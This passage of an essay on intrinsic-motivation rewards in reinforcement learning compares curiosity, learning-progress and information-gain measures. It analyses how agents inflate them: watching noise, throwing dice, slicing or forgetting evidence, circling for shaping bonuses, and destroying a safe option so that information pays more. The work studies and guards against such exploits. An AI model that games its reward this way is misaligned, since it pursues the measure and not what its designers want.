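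Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six tests, which covered three Atari games, each with and without random photographs added as noise. In Space Invaders, noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the method that had done best in the clean version lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, Learning Progress Monitoring began scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

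### When a poor filter is worse than none

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a different target, the improvement in the model's predictions over everything the agent has seen so far. Recalculating all those errors at every step would be far too slow, but most of the terms cancel. If the agent doesn't discount the future, each observation contributes the error the model makes on it now minus the error that will remain at the end of training. The remaining error is the noise floor. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate it, and the agent's reward is

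r = current error − estimated noise floor

This lets us compare Schmidhuber's two proposals by how each estimates the floor. Rewarding the raw error amounts to assuming that the floor is zero. Rewarding one step of improvement uses the error just after an update as the estimate. That estimate is poor while the model is still learning, and noisy because it comes from a single observation. If the critic's estimate of the floor is too low for some random transition, the agent keeps returning to that transition, and the extra data correct the estimate.

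The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, every visit produced a new random pattern. Each agent started on the noisy side of the border, took 35,000 steps, and was then scored on how well its model predicted the learnable half.

| What the agent earned reward for | Final error on the learnable half |
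|---|---|
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.736 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.858 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.220 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.348 |
| One step of improvement | 2.939 |
| Reaching rarely visited cells | 5.588 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 |

The critic's agent did almost as well as one that knew the true noise floor. Within 400 steps, the critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the correct value, long before the model had learned the patterns in the learnable half. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for an agent that moved at random.

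Moving at random beat three of the curiosity rewards, including the one-step measure of learning progress. This is partly because the grid has no walls, so a random walker easily wanders into the learnable half. Random moves would do much worse in a maze like the nine-room one. Even so, the result shows that a reward can be right in principle and still do harm when the estimate behind it is noisy. Hou and colleagues got good results from learning progress by averaging the old error, while *Curiosity-Critic* averages the error that will remain. The *Curiosity-Critic* method has not yet been tested on anything harder than this grid.

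### The die

All these filters assign no value to a random pattern because it reveals nothing about the rule that generates it. But an agent that sees the pattern does learn which pattern is on the screen. A new pattern of 200 random pixels resolves 200 bits of uncertainty about the present state of the world, and an agent rewarded for that kind of information would do very well in the noisy half of the grid.

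Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same problem in its simplest form, with a fair die. Let z be the face that has come up and o what the agent sees when it looks. Before looking, all six faces are equally likely, and afterwards there is no doubt, so

information gain about z = H(z) − H(z | o) = ln 6 − 0 ≈ 1.79 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Every further throw produces a new result and another 1.79 nats, so the agent can go on learning from the die for ever, even though nothing about the die is unknown.

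An agent that earns reward only for learning how a die is loaded, and that starts out thinking every possible loading equally likely, gains 0.34 nats from its first throw. After 600 throws in which each face has come up 100 times, the next throw gives it about 0.004 nats. It can expect to collect around 11 nats in total over 600 throws, while the agent with the fair die and a reward for each new face collects 1,075.

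The die's loading is a fixed parameter. As long as the agent remembers what it has seen, each throw leaves less to learn about the loading, and nothing the agent does with the die can restore that uncertainty. The face the die lands on, however, is a state. By throwing the die, the agent creates uncertainty about the face and then earns a reward for resolving it. This is manufactured surprise, even though the agent's reward contains no prediction error and its estimate of the information gain is exactly right.

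The obvious repair is to reward only information about fixed parameters. Caron and colleagues' result then applies, and throwing the die soon earns the agent almost nothing. But much of what an agent needs to know is about states. Once the agent knows how often it rains and that the weather forecast is right 80% of the time, tomorrow's forecast teaches it nothing about any parameter. It would earn nothing for checking, although the forecast is worth 0.5 to someone deciding about an umbrella. If the reward covers states as well, the agent will check the forecast, but it will also throw the die. Both observations resolve uncertainty about something that changes, and they differ only in that the weather affects a payoff. A designer who wants the agent to check the forecast and ignore the die therefore has to refer to payoffs, which the rival view was meant to avoid.

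Belikov calls this kind of behaviour "camping on a toy" and argues that it affects every reward based on information and probably can't be fixed by changing the agent. That seems too strong for information about fixed parameters, where the reward runs out unless the world keeps supplying new things to learn. Belikov proposes changing the environment so that every action uses energy. An agent low on energy would lose control of its movements, so it would have to leave its toy to recharge. This would interrupt the throwing, but a recharged agent would have the same reason to go back.

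### Watching monsters

Rhinehart and colleagues built agents of both kinds. They used information about the model's parameters to decide where to gather training data, and tested information about the current state as a reward in its own right. They warn that an agent rewarded for information about the current state may cause chaotic events whose outcomes it only partly understands. It would gain more information than by standing still, but end up less certain about the world.

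Their experiments show a milder form of this. In one environment, coloured particles drifted around a room, and the agent could stop a particle by tagging it. The agent rewarded for state information found the particles and watched them, but left them moving. In a version of the video game Doom, where monsters close in on the player, this agent turned until a monster was near and then kept it in view instead of shooting. The monster moved unpredictably, so watching it kept providing new information.

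An agent rewarded both for state information and for keeping the world unsurprising went slightly further. It could freeze a bouncing box, but it tended to pin the box against a wall instead, leaving it bouncing in the small gap. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that it did this because a moving box still supplied some information. These agents preserved sources of uncertainty that they could have removed, though none set out to create disorder.

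### Whether people are drawn to noise

Hou and colleagues took their idea from research suggesting that people monitor their own learning progress, which should protect them from the noisy television. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed the choices of 57.

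Each participant moved through a network of 61 states, shown as pictures on a screen, by choosing one of three buttons. A chain of six states led to a goal with a cash prize, and two other states were traps. One button along the chain led into a region of 50 states that contained no reward. Inside it, one button always led back to the chain, while the other two led to another of the 50 states at random. The participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. The experimenters set up the network so that, in practice, everyone would find the same goal each time, and they varied its value.

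People who had found only the 2-franc goal spent the most time in the random region. They had good reason to keep searching, since better prizes existed somewhere. But their searches were no shorter in the last rounds than in the second, whereas an ideal agent seeking information gain would have learned how the region worked and lost interest. Some of those who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the region, though they could earn no more money by doing so.

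Getting lost doesn't seem to explain this. When asked afterwards to draw a map, 30 of the 57 correctly reconstructed the whole path from the traps to the last state before the goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning models to the choices. In one, the agent sought novelty, meaning states it had rarely visited. In the others, it sought information gain, surprise, or only the cash. The novelty model fitted most participants best, with the information-gain model second. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. With 50 states to jump between, there was nearly always one a participant had hardly seen, so novelty lasted long after there was little left to learn about how the region worked.

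The models have about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of behaviour that may not reflect how people think. The task is also closer to changing channels or scrolling through videos on social media than to staring at static, because the participants chose when to jump and saw a distinct picture each time. They also gave up only time by exploring. These limits weaken the suggestion that people already have a better filter, though they are not reasons against building a machine with one.

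## Which measures of information can be inflated

An agent rewarded for information gain will study a bent coin until it knows the coin's bias and then leave it alone. An agent guided by decisions would do much the same if it had bets to place on the coin. For some formulas, but not all, the two camps may therefore agree about the formula and disagree only about whose decision the information should serve. An agent can inflate a measure of information if it can raise the total without ending up better informed, and this is possible with several natural measures even in a world without noise.

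### News that is worth something to somebody

Frankel and Kamenica found a test for this. Take a piece of news that moves someone's belief from q to p. Its value in a decision problem is

value of the news = V(p) − Σ_ω p(ω) u(a_old, ω)

Here V(p) is again the best expected payoff at belief p, and a_old is the act that looked best at the old belief q. This is the gain from acting on the news instead of keeping to the old plan, judged after the news arrives. For the walker, a forecast of dry weather is worth 1, because leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected payoff of 8, compared with 7 for taking it. A forecast of rain is worth nothing, because the walker was going to take the umbrella anyway. The two forecasts are equally likely, so the average is 0.5, the same value of information as before.

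Frankel and Kamenica call a measure valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, whoever faces that problem. They proved that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties:

- News that changes no belief counts as zero.
- No news counts as less than zero.
- Two signals have the same expected total in whichever order they arrive.

Every valid measure of information has a matching measure of uncertainty, which is the expected loss from not knowing the state. The forecast lowers the walker's expected loss from 1.5 to an average of 1.0, and this drop of 0.5 equals the average value of the news. The drop and the value match only on average. A forecast of rain is worth 0 as news but lowers the expected loss by 0.9, while a dry forecast is worth 1 and lowers it by 0.1.

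### Learning in slices

The condition about order rules out some measures that seem sensible, such as the distance between the old belief and the new one. Suppose an agent can look up the answer to a question and thinks yes and no are equally likely. Looking it up moves the agent's probability of "yes" by 0.5, to either 0 or 1.

Now suppose the agent first looks at a blurred copy of the answer, which is right 75% of the time. The belief moves by 0.25, to either 25% or 75%. From 75%, the real answer moves it up by 0.25 three times out of four and down by 0.75 otherwise, an average of 0.375. The average from 25% is the same, so the total movement is 0.625. The agent is credited with 25% more than the 0.5 it would get by seeing the answer directly, though it has learned the same fact. If the blurred copy had come after the answer, it would have added nothing, so the order matters and the measure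 isn't valid. Frankel and Kamenica proved that no metric on beliefs is valid, so the value of news is not a distance in any decision problem.

| How the agent learns the answer | Expected distance moved | Expected squared movement | Expected fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| In two steps, by way of 25% or 75% | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| In three steps, sometimes returning to 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 bit |

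The routes in the table are the best two-step and three-step plans for surprising an audience. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) studies how a novelist or a sports league should release information to people who enjoy surprise, measured by how far a belief moves. In the three-step plan, the second piece of news either settles the question or returns the audience to 50%, so the third can surprise them again. As the number of steps T grows, the highest possible total surprise grows with √T. Starting from 50%, it is roughly 0.4 × √T, so a hundred steps give about eight times as much surprise as revealing everything at once. Among plans that eventually reveal everything, doing so all at once gives the least surprise, which is why people dislike spoilers.

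For this to work, a novelist has to write some dull books in which the early suspect really did it. If every book had a twist, readers would expect one. An agent that blurs its own evidence meets this condition automatically, because it can't choose what the blurred copy will show.

Squared movement resists slicing because of an identity that Augenblick and Rabin use to test whether people update rationally. Let π be the current belief and π′ the next one, and measure uncertainty by π(1 − π). Then a little algebra gives

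(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

A Bayesian's next belief equals the current one on average, so the expected squared movement in belief always equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as π(1 − π) for a belief π. If the agent ends up certain, the expected total squared movement is π(1 − π) at the starting belief, however the evidence arrives. For an agent that starts at 50%, that is 0.25.

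Ely and colleagues describe this as a fixed budget of variance. Distance is the square root of squared movement, and the square roots of several small amounts add up to more than the square root of their total. An agent rewarded for distance therefore does best by dividing its budget into small pieces.

The identity holds only for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than the drop in their uncertainty justified. An agent whose beliefs moved too much in this way would earn too much reward even if the reward were based on squared movement.

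Frankel and Kamenica also considered a seller who is paid each time it changes a buyer's belief. The seller must reveal everything by the end of two periods, but can hold some of it back in the first. They proved that a payment that is never negative, and is zero when beliefs don't change, gives the seller no reason to delay if and only if it is a valid measure. Under such a payment, the seller is indifferent between prompt delivery and delay. Any scheme that makes prompt delivery strictly better in one case makes delay strictly better in another. An agent that earns a bonus for its own learning is in much the same position as this seller, since it controls how its evidence arrives.

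### Whose decision information gain serves

The fall in entropy passes the test because there is a decision problem behind it. Suppose a forecaster has to state a probability for each state, and then receives the logarithm of the probability given to the true one:

u(a, ω) = log₂ a(ω)

This is the log score, which I. J. Good described in 1952. The forecaster does best by reporting its actual belief, and its expected score is then minus the entropy of that belief. When it believes the chance of rain is 50%, it expects a score of −1. After seeing the forecast that is right 80% of the time, it expects −0.72, so that forecast is worth 0.28 to it, which is exactly the information gain in bits. The poorer forecast, right 60% of the time, is worth 0.03 to the forecaster and nothing to the walker. So information gain is a value of information, but for someone whose job is to state probabilities.

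The immunity proof therefore applies to the forecaster too. Static has no value to it, garbling never helps it, and its total gain can't exceed its initial entropy, which is why an agent could gain at most one bit from the bent coin. An information bonus still violates P1, but a designer could avoid this by rewarding the forecast itself, since the log score depends only on the report and the true state. But scoring a forecast requires someone to find out the true state, whereas a bonus for falling entropy requires only the agent's own beliefs. The entropy bonus would also reward an agent that became certain without evidence.

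Surprise also measures what information is worth to a forecaster. Suppose the forecaster's question is what will appear on the television next, and the agent gave picture x a probability of P(x). Seeing x is then worth −log₂ P(x) to the forecaster, which is the usual prediction-error reward. The formula is the same as before, but each new picture brings a new question, as each roll did for the agent with the fair die.

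If the question is fixed, the rival view does depend on whose decision matters, and Frankel and Kamenica offer a way to identify whose. They showed that, for a yes-or-no question, every valid measure is equivalent to a collection of simple decisions, each with two acts and a cutoff belief at which the best act switches. Weighting every cutoff r equally produces squared movement, up to a constant. Entropy comes from weighting each cutoff by 1/(r(1 − r)), which is about 25 times as high at a cutoff of 1% as at 50%.

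So an agent that counts bits behaves like someone who faces many decisions about long shots. The weights rise so steeply near 0 and 1 that their total is infinite, so no probability distribution over these simple decisions gives exactly the entropy measure. If the household robot's owners thought every cutoff equally likely, they should reward it for squared movement instead.

### The alarm and the display

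Passing the validity test doesn't guarantee that an agent will gather the most useful evidence available. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines what an agent would do if it maximised various rewards perfectly, which rules out poor training as a cause of failure.

This standard extends Blackwell's idea of garbling from signals to policies, or whole ways of behaving. An agent's record is everything it did and saw. One policy explores at least as well as another if someone could use the first agent's record to generate records like the second agent's, without knowing which world they are in. The imitation may use random numbers and may need a longer record, but it must be able to reach any desired accuracy in every possible world. If the reverse is impossible, the first policy explores strictly better.

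The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it makes a permanent choice between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play keeps the display running, and pressing buttons produces digits and random colours by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both cases.

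Inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can generate a display record at any time and copy in what it heard from the alarm. An agent that played never saw the inspection's answer and can't reconstruct it. However long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never, and the record so far is the same in both cases. Any rule for guessing the answer will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of them. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error in imitating inspection is (1 − s)/2, however long it waits.

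Several well-known rewards nevertheless lead the agent to play:

- One reward is larger for observations that have been rare so far. Over any run of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection, because a blank display soon stops being rare.
- Surprise has the same effect. The random colours supply one bit each time the display changes, and making the agent more patient doesn't help.
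- Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence a later observation. The buttons control the digit on a running display, which is worth half a bit per step on average.

Viteri and colleagues also built a small counterexample to compression progress, a version of learning progress that rewards an agent when its compressor finds a shorter description of everything seen so far. One button reveals an unknown bit, another returns a random bit, and every later observation repeats the first. If the designer fixes the compressor before assigning the buttons, there is always one arrangement in which pressing the useless button is optimal. The failure is limited because other policies may also be optimal, and designing the compressor with knowledge of the arrangement could remove the failure.

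Information gain is harder to inflate in the alarm example. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the alarm will never ring, and each possible delay is half as likely as the one before. Inspection yields strictly more information gain than play, and more squared movement, over any finite run or if the agent discounts the future at all.

The advantage disappears if the run is endless and the agent doesn't discount. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the alarm rings, the agent knows which world it is in, and if the alarm stays silent, the agent grows more and more confident that it will never ring. Its uncertainty falls to zero on average even if it never inspects, so every policy earns 2 bits in total and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

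How bad this is depends on the standard. However long a player waits, it still fails to imitate the inspection in some world, so it has explored badly by Viteri and colleagues' worst-case measure. But averaged over the agent's own prior, the missing answer matters less the longer the silence lasts. A decision-maker who shares that prior loses almost nothing if they can wait, but may lose a lot if they must act soon.

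### Three bits that earn more than four

In a worse form of the slicing problem, the agent permanently gives up evidence. Viteri and colleagues describe sixteen equally likely worlds, each labelled by four bits. One opening action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them, one at a time, and the agent can never learn the fourth.

Two of the four rewards compared, information gain and squared movement, are valid. The other two are absolute movement, which adds up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of all the worlds, and Hellinger movement, which adds up the squared changes in the square roots of those probabilities. Orseau and colleagues had proposed both absolute and Hellinger movement for their knowledge-seeking agents.

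| Reward, added up without discounting | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared movement | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent earns one unit of absolute movement each time it halves the number of possible worlds, whether it starts with sixteen worlds or four. Three halvings therefore earn 3, while going straight from sixteen worlds to one earns less than 2. An agent that maximizes this measure would rather learn three bits one at a time than all four at once, even though it would always have to guess the fourth bit. This preference holds at any discount factor of 0.9 or above.

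Both rewards that fail here lead the agent to inspect the alarm, even on the endless run, where an agent rewarded for information gain would be indifferent. An invalid measure can therefore lead to the right choice in some environments, but its designer has to check each one separately.

### When better evidence always earns more

Viteri and colleagues proved a guarantee for agents that consider finitely many possible worlds and give each a nonzero prior probability. If the reward is the expected rise in any continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs, over an unlimited run without discounting, then a strictly better explorer always gets more reward. If some available policy can imitate every other one, the policies with the most reward are exactly those that can do so. Negative entropy and the sum of squared probabilities are both such scores, so the guarantee covers both information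 gain and squared movement.

The proof considers an agent that swaps its evidence for a garbled version. If this hardly lowers the score, the beliefs based on the two must be nearly the same, and then somebody could nearly rebuild the original evidence from the garbled version. This shows only that the average error across worlds is small. But if the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε means that the error in any one world is at most ε/a. With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, there may be no least likely world, and then the argument breaks down. The guarantee still holds for some infinite sets of worlds, under extra conditions that the alarm doesn't meet.

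The 80% signal was worthless next to the safe option because the graph of V has a flat floor, even though the signal is certainly better evidence than none. The log-score forecaster's value function is strictly convex, with no flat regions, so the forecaster gains a little from every improvement in its evidence. A designer who wants an agent to learn everything it can should therefore reward it as a forecaster, but a designer who cares about a single decision might consider most of that learning a waste.

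The guarantee covers only agents that know the full list of possible worlds and maximise perfectly. A reward also can't make complete exploration possible in an environment that prevents it. In one example, the agent can read either of two unknown bits but never both, and no policy is strictly better than any other.

Viteri and colleagues constructed another score for arbitrary sets of worlds, which adds up the agent's errors in imitating a long list of possible experiments. It always rises when exploration strictly improves, but no general algorithm can calculate it. They tested a short version on 22 small sets of worlds, where the agent planned three steps ahead and then had to imitate records four steps long. The new score led to smaller errors than squared movement in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. It had no wins in an earlier benchmark, and they don't claim that it is better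 in general.

### Forgetting and relearning for a bonus

None of these results covers an agent that erases its notes. Frankel and Kamenica deliberately leave out changes of belief that a Bayesian could never make, such as going from certainty back to doubt. A designer who starts with a valid measure may therefore still have to decide what reward to give when the agent forgets.

If the agent learns the answer to a fifty-fifty question, forgets it and looks it up again, its reward depends on how the designer counts the information gained and lost.

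| What the designer pays for | Learning | Forgetting | Relearning | Gain from each further lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in entropy, with a charge for rises | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls in entropy, with no charge for rises | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New record lows in entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared movement | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the designer counts only the gains, the agent can gain one bit per lap indefinitely. Squared movement is worse in one respect, because it rewards the agent for forgetting as well as for relearning. The identity no longer prevents this exploit, because a drop in belief from certainty to 50% violates Bayes' rule.

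Counting only the gains also makes slicing work again, even for an agent that never forgets. In the three-step plan, the belief sometimes returns from 75% to 50%, which raises the entropy by 0.19 bits. If the designer ignores that rise and rewards the next drop in entropy in full, the expected total reward is 1.09 bits for learning a one-bit answer.

Engineers met the same problem with rewards that have nothing to do with information. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its goal, and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to bonuses that don't cancel around a loop. They showed that a designer can safely add a bonus of the form

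F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s and s′ are the old and new states, γ is the discount factor and φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added bonus has this guarantee.

The method works because the sum telescopes. With no discounting, the bonuses over T steps add up to

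(φ₁ − φ₀) + (φ₂ − φ₁) + … + (φ_T − φ_{T−1}) = φ_T − φ₀

since every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A loop that ends where it began earns nothing.

*BAMDP Shaping* extends this from the agent's position in the world to everything it has observed. If φ is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, the undiscounted bonus equals the fall in entropy, and it is negative when entropy rises. This kind of bonus doesn't change which way of learning is best, so a designer searching for a good learning algorithm won't end up with one that chases the bonus.

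An ordinary learning agent needs a stronger condition, because it may learn to favour whatever behaviour leaves the potential high at the end of an episode. *BAMDP Shaping* shows that this distortion eventually disappears if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, because the potential reaches a point where it can barely rise any further, and the bonus can no longer make a bad policy look good.

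The paper lists information gain among the rewards that meet this condition, but it does so only on average. Honest evidence can move an agent's confidence from 90% back to 50%, which raises its entropy. Rewarding record lows in entropy meets the condition exactly and also prevents the agent from gaining reward by forgetting.

In an experiment with a hundred levers, only one gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding one. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls never ran out, so the agent kept leaving the rewarding lever to pull others.

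Another test used the car in a valley, which has to rock back and forth to climb out. A reward for distance from the bottom taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't speed up learning. Using the greatest distance so far got the car to the goal sooner. The same approach can fix curiosity rewards. If the designer rewards only record accuracy on a fixed set of test cases, an agent watching static soon stops receiving reward.

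This safety also means the bonus gives the agent no lasting reason to learn. With discounting and a bounded potential, the bonuses over an endless run add up to −φ₀, which the agent can't change, so an agent that learns the answer at once gets the same total as one that never learns it. The bonus can still help an agent find good behaviour sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with suitably adjusted estimates of how good each action is. Such a bonus suits an agent with a task, but is useless for the household robot waiting a week for its chores. The robot needs a run with a definite end and no discounting, so that the final term φ_T remains and it earns reward for what it knows when the week is over.

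Penalizing rises in entropy would also remove the gain from throwing a die, if the potential covers the face that is showing, because each throw raises the agent's uncertainty about the face by as much as the next look lowers it. But the agent would then have a reason to stop things from changing, because it would be penalized for every change it couldn't predict. The penalty also works only if the potential covers the question from the start, so an agent that can add its own questions could still earn a reward for answering them.

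## Creating decision problems to make information pay

A designer who wants an agent to look things up could reward it for the value of information instead of for bits. The agent would then earn nothing from a die or static that affects no payoff. But the value of information depends on the acts and payoffs, which an agent can often change. If it earns a bonus whenever information improves a decision, it has a reason to create decisions that it would make badly without information.

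### A guide or a payment

An agent can calculate the value of information without receiving that value as a reward. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an assistant that works this way. Suppose a user asks it to book a flight to London and doesn't mention a budget. For each question it might ask, the assistant considers the possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and compares the average utility with that of acting at once. It then subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. If no question adds more utility than the penalty takes away, the assistant books the flight.

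The assistant's score is the payoff of its final act minus a penalty for its questions. The assistant uses the value of information to choose what to ask, but that value isn't part of its score, so it would gain nothing by making the request more confusing. Across four kinds of task, this rule for choosing questions matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to planning household tasks. Its assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, its reasoning often favored answering first and letting them correct it. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification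 in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent whose training directly rewards the information gained from its questions.

Rewarding the value of information counts it twice. With V(p) again standing for the best expected payoff without looking,

expected payoff after looking = V(p) + VOI

The agent already receives this payoff when it acts. A bonus with weight β raises its total to

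V(p) + (1 + β) × VOI = (1 + β) × (payoff after looking) − β × V(p)

The last term is subtracted, so for any given payoff after looking, the agent does better if it would have done worse without looking.

An agent that plans ahead properly doesn't need the extra term. *BAMDP Shaping* gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat, next to a bush that occasionally has better food. The best plan accounts for what the caterpillar would do after checking the bush, so it includes the trip exactly when the later meals make up for the energy and the delay. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) makes the same point about active inference, a framework in which agents add expected information gain to expected payoff. An optimal planner already balances exploring against using what it knows, and the added term helps an agent approximate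 that planner.

The best argument for a bonus is that most learning agents don't plan like this. *BAMDP Shaping* notes that common algorithms ignore what information will be worth later. If an agent assigns a look a value of only V(p), adding the value of information once corrects the error. But the agent also receives the better payoff when it acts, and once it has learned to expect that payoff, the bonus counts the same improvement a second time.

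### Destroying the safe option

In the running example, states G and B are equally likely. A yields 10 in G and nothing in B, C yields nothing in G and 10 in B, and Safe yields 9 in both. Suppose the agent can destroy Safe before it looks, and receives a bonus equal to the value of information in whatever problem remains.

| What the agent does | Payoff without looking | Value of information | Payoff after looking | Payoff plus bonus |
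|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps Safe, sees the 80% signal | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Destroys Safe, sees the 80% signal | 5 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Keeps Safe, learns the state | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Destroys Safe, learns the state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Without Safe, the agent has to gamble on A or C, so learning the state is worth 5 instead of 1, and the 80% signal is worth 3 instead of 0. If the agent will see only the 80% signal, destroying Safe lowers its real payoff by 1, but the bonus more than makes up for this.

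The bonus can be small. With the 80% signal, the agent destroys Safe if 8 + 3β is more than 9, so any weight above a third is enough. With the 95% signal, any positive weight is enough, because the agent would never choose Safe after seeing that signal and loses nothing by destroying it. Even the weight of 0.01 that Burda and colleagues used in their Atari games would make destroying Safe worth 0.04.

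The agent destroys Safe only if two premises fail. The information bonus violates P1, as any such bonus does, and destroying Safe violates P2, which holds the acts and payoffs fixed. If P2 fails but there is no bonus, the agent compares 9 with 8 and keeps Safe. If there is a bonus but the agent can't change the problem, V(p) is fixed, and the agent still prefers whichever free signal leads to the best decisions. However, it would pay too much for information. With a weight of 1, it would pay up to 2 to learn the state, although learning it is worth only 1.

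*BAMDP Shaping* divides the value of an agent's situation into the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth if the agent had learned nothing, and the value of information, which is the rest. For an agent that knows the state, destroying Safe lowers the value of opportunity from 9 to 5 and raises the value of information from 1 to 5. The total is still 10, but a bonus for the value of information alone would reward the agent for destroying Safe.

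A designer could prevent this by always measuring the bonus against the original problem. An agent that destroyed Safe and then got 8 would get a bonus of −1, because it could have had 9 without looking. However, this bonus is the payoff minus a constant, so, like a telescoping reward, it doesn't change which plan is best. The designer would also have to write down the original problem, which is difficult if the agent will meet problems the designer never thought of.

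### When every signal becomes more valuable

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, identifies which changes to a decision problem make information more valuable. Every signal is worth at least as much as before, whatever the prior, exactly when the new V minus the old V is convex.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) compares two decision problems, L and M, with the same finite set of states. Every signal is at least as valuable in M as in L, at every prior, if and only if M is equivalent to L plus an independent decision problem N that the agent faces at the same time. The agent chooses one act in L and one in N, neither choice restricts the other, and the payoffs add. Two problems are equivalent here if they have the same best expected payoff at every belief.

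One direction of the proof is easy. Since the choices are independent, the best pair of acts consists of the best act in each problem, so

V_M(p) = V_L(p) + V_N(p)

The values of a signal then add in the same way, and by Good's theorem its value in N can't be negative. Adding N therefore never makes a signal less valuable.

For the other direction, suppose that every signal is worth at least as much in M as in L. Write h for V_M − V_L. Subtracting the two values of information gives

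Σₛ P(s) h(pₛ) ≥ h(p)

for every prior and every signal, which means that h is convex. Now, a convex curve is the upper edge of all the straight lines that never rise above it. In the graph of V, each act was a straight line whose heights at the two ends were its payoffs in the two states. So each straight line under h can serve as an act, with its end heights as payoffs. Together these acts form a decision problem N whose best expected payoff is exactly h, and adding N to L gives M. With more than two states, flat surfaces take the place of the lines.

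Adding a second problem is different from adding options to the first. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, illustrates this with a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Someone who chooses both a starter and a dessert values any information about the restaurant at least as much as someone who chooses only a starter. Someone who can have only one dish, either a starter or a dessert, may value it less, because the dessert might be so reliable that the diner no longer needs to know anything about the starters.

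Whitmeyer worked out when adding a single option makes every signal at least as valuable as before. The new option must be the best act at some beliefs, and it must replace only one of the existing acts at those beliefs. Suppose a doctor can either put an injured hand in a cast or do nothing. If surgery becomes available, the doctor will use it only when confident that a bone is broken and displaced, and would otherwise have used a cast. This makes information more valuable. Gentle exercises would instead replace both a cast and doing nothing when the doctor is unsure, so evidence that shifts the doctor's opinion slightly may no longer affect the treatment.

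Safe is like the exercises. Adding it to A and C makes it the best choice at some beliefs where A was best and some where C was, and at a prior of 50% it lowers the value of learning the state from 5 to 1. A bolder option can raise that value. Suppose the agent can choose A, C, Safe or an act that pays 11 in G and loses 30 in B. This bold act is better than A only if the agent is at least about 97% sure of G, so it replaces only A as the best choice, and learning the state is worth 1.5 instead of 1. The bold act also fits De Lara's theorem, because offering it is equivalent to offering a separate bet that wins 1 in G and loses 30 in B, which the agent can decline.

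Removing options is less promising for an agent that wants information to be valuable everywhere. Whitmeyer proved that if removing options makes some signals more valuable, it makes others less valuable at some prior, unless the removed options were useless or no useful ones remain. For example, if the walker loses the umbrella, there is nothing left to decide, so the forecast is worthless.

Destroying Safe can also make a signal less valuable. Suppose the agent thinks G is 60% likely and can take a test that confirms G one time in three when G is true, and otherwise shows nothing. With Safe available, the test is worth 0.2, because one time in five it lets the agent switch from 9 to a certain 10. Without Safe, the agent would already choose A, and neither test result makes another option better, so the test is worth nothing.

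But to gain a bonus, an agent only needs to raise the value of the signal it expects to see. At the same 60% prior, destroying Safe raises the value of the 80% signal from 0 to 2. The real payoff falls from 9 to 8, while payoff plus bonus rises from 9 to 10.

### Raising stakes, spoiling defaults and placing side bets

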